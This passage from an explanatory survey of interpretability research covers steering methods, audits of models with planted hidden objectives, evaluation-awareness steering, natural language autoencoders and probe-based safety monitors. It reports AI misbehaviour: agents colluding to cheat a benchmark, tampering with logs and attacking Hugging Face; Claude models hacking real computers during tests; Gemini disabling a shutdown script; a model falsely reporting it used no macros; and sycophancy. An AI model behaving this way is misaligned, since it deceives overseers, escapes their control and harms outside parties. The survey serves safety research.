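The selected features scored about three times as high as the SAEs in AxBench, and nearly as high as LoRA at layer 20. But part of the gain appeared in the rerun, before any selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge might explain this early gain. At layer 31, selection raised the score by only about a fifth. Dropping a feature also removes its concept from the test, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. A developer who needs a particular concept may find that its feature was dropped.

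Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute more of steering's weak results to the features' labels. They matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums. Removing the step that checks a feature's effect on the output made little difference, which suggests that accurate labels mattered more than Arad's kind of selection. Prompting still scored higher, and its score improved with the new labels, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler to follow. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's harder labels, so the comparison with it is loose.

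Other researchers are still looking for a reliable way to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that it is not best to use only the features whose activity best predicts a behaviour. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, so the paper suggests including the other features that share the concept.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026, Anthropic) examines which later features each feature feeds into. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", two features that both seem to represent green are active. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged. The second feature feeds into features for the colour codes that programmers use, and suppressing it changes the answer to a question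 about green's code.

In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked to rank the candidates in each group, where only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's average rank was 0.457 when Claude saw only the texts that activate each feature. This is the standard way of describing a feature, and it was barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and its later connections improved the average to 0.355. Both figures come from very few cases.

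### Training the steering itself

Researchers can learn a direction from examples instead of searching for a ready-made one. *ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, the approach behind LoReFT. LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, and the paper reports that it beat the strongest existing lightweight fine-tuning methods on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. On AxBench, LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model and came second on the larger one.

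This result can count for or against interpretability, depending on how one classifies ReFT. Orgad and colleagues list ReFT as a success because findings about how models represent concepts inspired it, but AxBench counts LoReFT among the fine-tuning baselines that interpretability methods have to beat. The learned change can work without anyone understanding it, so it is better evidence that activations are a good place to intervene than that reading them is useful.

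Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that earlier steering methods used the wrong training objective. Most learned to imitate answers that contain the target concept. The new method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains a steering direction so that the model prefers the first answer when the direction is added and the second when it is removed. Across four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat steering methods trained by imitation and substantially narrowed, but did not close, the gap with prompting.

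*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) steers a model by imitating the effect of a prompt. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token, whereas a prompt affects some tokens much more than others. The method uses activations from cases in which a prompt worked to learn how strongly to steer each token. It compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on giving a model a persona. Prompting remains stronger on IFEval, which tests more complex instructions, because a single direction can't represent them all. The method also needs a working prompt to learn from.

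By late 2026, steering had caught up with prompting on some simple tasks but not on complex instructions. The steering methods that come closest learn from examples of the desired behaviour or from a working prompt. SAE features come close to LoRA when chosen with care but are far behind when chosen by their published labels. These results can't be combined into a single ranking, because the researchers tested different concepts and sometimes different models. They also come from small open models, and prompting may have a larger advantage in the best current models.

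### Side effects and unreliable effects

Steering pushes a model's activations away from the values that training produced, and a strong enough push damages the output. In AxBench, every steering method made the model worse at following instructions as the strength increased. In the earlier of the two layers tested, increasing the strength eventually made the model worse at including the concept too. At high strength, Arad's "hair" feature made the model repeat the word "hair". Jørgensen and Hansen, though they defend SAEs, call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

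AxBench's three scores can miss subtler damage. A steered model might write a fluent, relevant answer about baseball but become worse at arithmetic or easier to jailbreak. The perplexity of Li's models rose sharply even as their truthfulness improved, and Tang and colleagues found that steering with persona vectors can change how often attacks succeed while barely changing MMLU scores. Researchers have started to build tests for such side effects, including the suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which assesses steering methods along several dimensions.

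The same intervention can also work on one input and fail on another. Anthropic's colour-code feature changed the answer to one question about green but not the other. Li's truthful directions helped with most of TruthfulQA's categories, with no clear pattern in which ones benefited most. A developer who tests steering on a few prompts therefore can't assume it will behave the same way for every user.

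The right strength also varies by feature, so Jørgensen and Hansen tuned it separately for each one, using 20 graded responses at each of 20 strengths, or 400 per feature. Prompting doesn't require this search, though people often try several wordings.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. Probing, steering and unlearning all begin with a concept that somebody has already named, so a developer can put it in a prompt or collect examples of it. A probe trained on the original activations also has more information than one trained on an SAE's reconstruction. An SAE produces a list of concepts that nobody has to specify in advance, which is useful for open questions such as which qualities of a headline make people click on it. Features learned from headlines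 included protest, economic inequality and direct requests to the reader.

The distinction fits much of the evidence. SAEs did worse than the alternative when Farrell and colleagues used them to remove biological knowledge, but SAE features helped Bhalla and colleagues notice the pond stories in Olmo's training data. The distinction is not a strict rule, since CRISP later used SAEs to outperform other unlearning methods, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving.

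The use of SAEs for discovery also needs to be compared with other methods. A language model can read a thousand headlines and propose explanations, and an ordinary probe revealed some of the same dataset flaws as an SAE. An SAE's list of features may also be incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can still find something nobody had thought of, but its failure to find a problem is weak evidence that the problem isn't there.

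### When a prompt won't do

AxBench tests models trained to follow instructions on tasks that are easy to state as instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen say that this can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. Whether the baseline is fair doesn't matter to a developer who wants a chatbot to talk about baseball, but in some situations prompts work badly or can't be used.

Changing a model's activations can work better than prompting when the user is working against the developer. If the system prompt tells a model to avoid a subject, a user can write a message that gets the model to ignore the rule. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared prompting with RePS, which changes the activations, at suppressing concepts and found that RePS withstood attacks of this kind that defeated the prompt. The change isn't an instruction in the conversation, so the user can't tell the model to ignore it.

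Editing a model's activations can also work better than prompting when the model doesn't do what the instruction asks. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, for example, it worked better than warnings against bias. AxBench would not reveal this advantage, because it tests concepts that a model can readily include when asked.

Prompting can also spoil a measurement. If a tester wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, telling it that the situation is real may make it suspicious. Steering against evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds no words to the prompt. This use of steering should be compared with other ways of making a test convincing, such as more realistic scenarios, and a benchmark about mentioning apple trees doesn't make that comparison.

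## Audits: blind tests, pre-release checks and incident investigations

An audit is a search for faults in a model that its developer may not know about. SAEs did poorly on benchmarks that specified the concept to look for, but they should be better suited to audits, where the concept isn't known in advance. Nobody knows the right answer in a real audit, so a persuasive finding about the model's internals is hard to check. Researchers have therefore hidden faults in models and tested who could find them.

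### A planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the secret aim of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model grades answers during training, as a stand-in for human judges.) They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless liking for recipes with chocolate to a harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal why. It also began to act on preferences outside the 47, which suggests it had learned the general aim as well as a list of habits.

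Four teams that knew nothing about the aim or the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show which of the two mattered. Later evidence suggests that the data did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on other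 text. The first SAE may have done little more than help the agent search the data for the incriminating documents, which a developer who has the data can do directly.

In another game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that conversation alone was also not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test much larger. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

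An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one further tool at a time. Three of these tools change how the agent samples text from the model:

- Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text, outside the format of a chat.
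- User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer.

In a second version of each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour, % |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5 |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0 |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2 |
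| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The five internal tools included SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest models, but that format suits models trained on documents. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

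In individual runs, an internal tool could produce a good clue and still not help the agent. One model was trained to cheat on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. SAEs did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, compared with 15 for two of the behavioural tools.

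The comparison isn't quite even. The behavioural tools did no better than chat until the researchers added a helper to vary the prompts, whereas the SAE and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts. A model that flatters Anthropic's staff may show no sign of it on such prompts, and a helper might have improved the internal tools too. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer internal traces than naturally arising faults, which would have made the internal tools' task easier than in a real audit. Several of the researchers, including Marks, work at Anthropic, so hostility to interpretability is unlikely to explain the result.

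### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known real audit took place before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic, reporting on its own product, says in the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model) that the audit was, to its knowledge, the first such investigation of a frontier model's internals.

The audit began because of a concern that good scores on the behavioural tests might not carry over to real use. As training went on, the model's responses mentioned more often that a scenario looked artificial, and models that mention this rarely do anything harmful.

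Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared a snapshot from early in post-training with the finished model. On scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were among those whose activity had risen most. The researchers then looked for the same change without using activations, by exaggerating the difference between two versions' scores for each possible next token:

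amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model unchanged. As α increased, the responses mentioned being in a test more often and earlier.

Neither result shows whether the recognition affects behaviour. To find out, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time while the model ran. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing each direction made the model mention tests less often. In the table, "misaligned" means the model took the harmful action the scenario invited.

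| Test | Mentioned being tested, % | Misaligned, % | Misaligned with the most effective direction suppressed, % | Claude Sonnet 4 misaligned, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | 8–9 | about 11 |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

Most directions produced misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer on the first test, and some produced none. Picking the worst of 14 exaggerates the effect somewhat. But suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so neither chance nor general damage to the model explains the rise well.

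Retellings tend to simplify the case. Google DeepMind's team cites about 8%, which is the top of the range on one test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes the model as having apparently learned to recognise when it was "being set up". The model's recognition of the tests does not fully explain why the scores fell to zero. With its evaluation awareness suppressed, the model still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4, and far better on research sabotage. Features for harmful AI characters had also become less active during training, which suggests a real improvement. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the gain on certain tests.

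Even that conclusion depends on what the directions represent. In one conversation, after the researchers suppressed the feature for suspicious content, the model trained a system on private data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this broke the rules. The model may have done this because it now believed the situation was real. The feature might also carry some general wariness, in which case suppressing it would make a model less careful in real situations too. Anthropic thinks such an overlap is unlikely, because none of the directions seems to be about good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

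The audit gave Anthropic evidence of how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test. Transcripts showed that the model often suspected one, but they couldn't show how it would have acted otherwise. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, also couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness had lowered the rates it measured. Excluding the runs that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them once the researchers suppressed a direction that represents being tested. Anthropic did not compare steering with more realistic scenarios, though it expects awareness to matter less in those.

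Anthropic released the model and presented the finding as a reason to trust its own tests less and improve them, rather than as a fault it had to correct first. The audit improved the company's knowledge of the model, but there is no sign that it changed the model or the decision to release it. Anthropic has continued to run similar checks, and in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 it reports that the model's internals appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

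### Turning activations into text

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active features, which somebody then has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces a short written explanation of an activation instead. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few lines of text about it. The second sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the difference:

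error = sum of (original number − reconstructed number)²

In a made-up example, the activation is two numbers, (0.6, 0.8). The first copy writes "a recipe, probably with chocolate", and the second turns this text into (0.6, 0.7), for a squared error of 0.01. If the first copy had written "a legal contract" and the second had produced (0.8, −0.6), the squared error would have been 2. The first copy learns to write whatever text helps the second reconstruct the activation.

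This training doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

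NLA explanations contain some invented details. One explanation, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, especially those that recur over several tokens, and then checking any conclusion by another method. The method also takes a lot of compute, because explaining each activation requires generating about 500 tokens.

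Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the explanations showed that the model was representing the user as really Russian well before it wrote any Russian and before the prompt offered any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. Anthropic credits NLAs with helping its researchers find the data that caused the fault.

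This audit finding comes closest to a repair of the model, because faulty examples are easy to delete. But the published account ends with the discovery, so the effect of a repair is unknown. A simple program that compares the language of each question with that of its answer would also have found the examples, if somebody had thought to run it. The idea of looking for mismatched languages came from the NLA, though an engineer who saw the model answer English questions in Russian might well have checked the training data for them anyway.

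In a second case from the same audit, the interpretability findings changed only the diagnosis. The researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might look like deception. The NLA's output suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and that signs of deception appeared only as it wrote the number. A separate analysis of SAE features supported the explanation that the model had precomputed the answer.

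In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, one task forbade macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. A reader of the transcript could see both the macro and the false statement. The NLA's output also described a motive that the model had not written down, which was to mislead the task's grader.

NLAs have also extended the work on evaluation awareness. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as aware if the explanation of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Awareness was 4% in a sample of real coding sessions, where the only two cases were conversations about designing tests. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*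 gives 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations. The SWE-bench figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can recognise a famous benchmark without suspecting that its honesty is being tested.

The measure rose when the researchers steered the model toward awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. But nobody knows the model's true level of awareness, and on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding which tests need more realism than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

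Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model with the planted objective. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. With an NLA and conversation, the agent could find the objective without access to training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and SAEs didn't reliably help in any combination. The NLA result is the best controlled evidence that an internal tool can add something to an audit, particularly for outsiders, who rarely see a company's training data.

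The NLA test had some advantages that an audit of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The researchers placed the NLA at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for the planted aim, and the output of NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models. They also added a clause to the grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals would count, because the old rules had undervalued it. The NLA didn't help an agent that could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, because the agent found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or something similar.

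### The cybersecurity test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computers during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them online. The tests also ran without the safeguards used on released models.

Interpretability was not used to find these cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents involving six of those runs, and it disclosed a fourth incident by early September. A separate incident happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

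Anthropic's assessment in September used several methods to investigate whether the models had sincerely believed that the targets were imaginary. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, summarises these methods. Investigators read the models' written reasoning, in which the models noted several times that the next step would work whether the target was real or simulated. They also replayed scenarios with stronger hints that the target was real. The hints made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and only unmistakable evidence made it stop. Investigators also questioned the model partway through and read its activations with NLAs.

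Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This is more worrying than an honest mistake about a simulation, and fixing it would take more than a better-configured test environment, which wouldn't make a model more careful.

The NLA results matched those of the other methods, but the case for the diagnosis would be nearly as strong without the NLAs. The replays directly tested whether believing in a simulation explained the behaviour, and the written reasoning was unusually frank. Anthropic lists limits for each method, including that NLAs can invent things and that models don't write down everything they compute. An internal check is useful as a second opinion here because the model's own account is hard to trust fully. When questioned, the model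 admitted more if it was told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, along with interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

### Cases solved without looking inside

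Other serious faults have been found, and some have disappeared, without anyone examining a model's activations. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later blamed a combination of changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its other test results looked good.

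The release was completely reversed, and no internal finding described here has affected a product as much. Interpretability might have exposed the problem earlier, since persona vectors for flattery can flag training data. But the obvious omission was a behavioural test for flattery, which is much simpler to build.

In the second case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed what looked like self-preservation. While working through a list of tasks, it sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut down its computer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated in 2025. Both specialise in interpretability, but they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was treating the unfinished tasks as its most important instruction. They then changed the prompt to say plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting.

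Rewriting the prompt changed one suspected cause and kept the rest the same, much as steering did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the transcript. The method worked because the suspected cause was an ambiguity in the instructions, which a clearer prompt can remove.

The largest investigation of this kind followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when a large group of them began to cooperate. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype. OpenAI never intended to release it, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

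Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they learned, and Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, summarises the findings using agents' transcripts and messages. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with logs. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined.

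noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents left more than 70,000 messages on the board and that the likely motive was to learn how the scoring system worked. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fakes. Activations might not have solved this problem, because investigators usually obtain them after the event by running the model over the saved text. A fake transcript would therefore produce misleading activations too, unless the company had stored the original ones.

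OpenAI's response also relied on what models write and do. Fortune (2026) reports that the company now monitors its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely. This changes the system around the model, as do deployed monitors that read activations.

Transcripts may not always be enough. In these cases, the agents planned their attack in plain language, and Gemini wrote down the confusion that explained its behaviour. Investigators would have much less to work with if a model reasoned silently or wrote misleading reasons. So far, though, the faults with the largest public consequences have been visible in what models wrote and did, provided someone looked in the right place.

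### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

OpenAI nevertheless looked for help with interpretability that summer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire while staff rushed to understand the security breaches. Goodfire's investors include OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire but did not.

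On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Assessors can get access to training data, source code, unreleased model versions and OpenAI's researchers, depending on what an assessment needs. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed.

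Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's platform to examine models' internals, aiming to monitor training runs and find and fix faults in them. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the extra work on interpretability but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who agree.

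Doubts about independence matter less for whether interpretability improves models, because a contractor whose findings go straight to the people training a model is better placed to change it than an auditor who publishes a report months later. But outsiders will hear about the results from two companies with a commercial interest in them. Outsiders could judge the collaboration much better if OpenAI recorded, before acting on each finding, what its researchers already suspected from ordinary tests and what they had planned to do about it.

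## Monitors that read activations in deployed systems

An audit examines a model over days or weeks, but a monitor has to check every conversation as it happens, so running cost matters almost as much as accuracy. This favours probes. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both compared probes with the ordinary alternative, a language model that screens the same text. In both comparisons, a probe that passed doubtful cases to a language model did about as well as the language model alone, at a small fraction of the cost.

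### Why a probe is cheap

A language model that screens conversations has to process every word itself. According to Anthropic, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. A probe avoids nearly all of this work, because the monitored model has already computed its activations in order to write its answer. The probe only has to weight them and add them up:

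score = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + … + constant

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the computation needed to monitor a model with 27 billion parameters, assuming it has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, at two operations per parameter. By the same rule, the monitored model needs 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the computation and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

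### When harmful requests are rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if nearly all the traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90 harmful requests and flags 9,999 harmless ones. If a company blocked every flagged request, more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

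A cascade deals with this by sending the flagged requests to a slower, more thorough classifier. If a language model with the same error rates reads those 10,089 requests, it confirms 81 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags about 100 of the others. False refusals fall a hundredfold, and the language model has to read only 1% of the traffic. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second stage removes few false alarms.

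### Long inputs to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because security professionals have good reasons to ask similar questions, such as how a past breach worked.

Their first probes did reasonably well on short prompts but failed on very long ones, such as a request attached to several code repositories. The standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. In a made-up example, the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. The probe flags the request in a 100-token prompt, where the average is 0.2, but misses it in a 100,000-token prompt, where the average is almost −1.

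Taking the highest single score solves that problem but creates another, since one of 100,000 harmless tokens may well score +3 by chance. Kramár and colleagues' compromise was to average the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. A stray +3 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.6, while ten tokens from the harmful request still average +5. (The actual probe gives some tokens more weight than others, and learns the weights.)

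The table compares these designs with Gemini models that read the text and follow a fixed prompt. The long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The disguised attacks were harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to make them harder to recognise. The weighted error combines results from these tests and several others, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

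| Classifier | False alarms on long inputs, % | Missed short attacks, % | Missed long attacks, % | Missed disguised attacks, % | Weighted error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Probe, learned weights | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Probe, highest scores | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Probe, ten-token windows | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
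| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

The windowed probe was trained only on short prompts. Training the learned-weights probe on long inputs as well gave a slightly lower weighted error (2.38%) but took 22 times as much compute.

One of Kramár and colleagues' probes had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro, which doesn't support their claim that it outperformed all the language models. Elsewhere in the paper they call the performance "comparable", which is fairer. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The language models were at a disadvantage because nobody had fine-tuned them for the task, although eight other prompts worked no better than the original.

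Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the remaining 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, and a cascade of this kind could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Constitutional classifiers for Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their synthetic training data is generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have got past Claude's training. That version also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

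That version judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange in which each half looked innocent. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced it with a classifier that reads both together, which was more robust but cost 50% more. They then put a smaller language model in front of it to screen the traffic. In the final system, a linear probe that reads all of Claude's layers does the screening. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

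final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Testers attacked each system, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused, % |
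|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest measure of what the probe added, because both systems are cascades. The probe cut computation by a factor of eight. It may also have made the system more robust, but the evidence for this is weak. Testers found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts, and at the earlier cascade's rate they would have found 1.7. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounties for testers changed, which makes the comparison less reliable. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no attack on the final system answered all eight questions in that much detail.

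The cascade refused slightly more traffic with the probe than without it. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against the original 2025 system rather than the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, which would affect users such as biologists.

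The probe worked well alongside the Haiku classifier because the two made different errors. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than another language model's did, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. This supports Anthropic's statement that the two methods are complementary. The evidence is weaker for its claim that attackers find a model's internals much harder to manipulate than its output. In Google DeepMind's tests, the windowed probe missed fewer of the publicly known jailbreaks than Flash did (2.4% against 8.7%) but twice as many of the disguised attacks.

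### What the companies say they have deployed

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They give no results from live traffic, and the word "informed" doesn't establish how closely the deployed probes resemble the ones in the paper.

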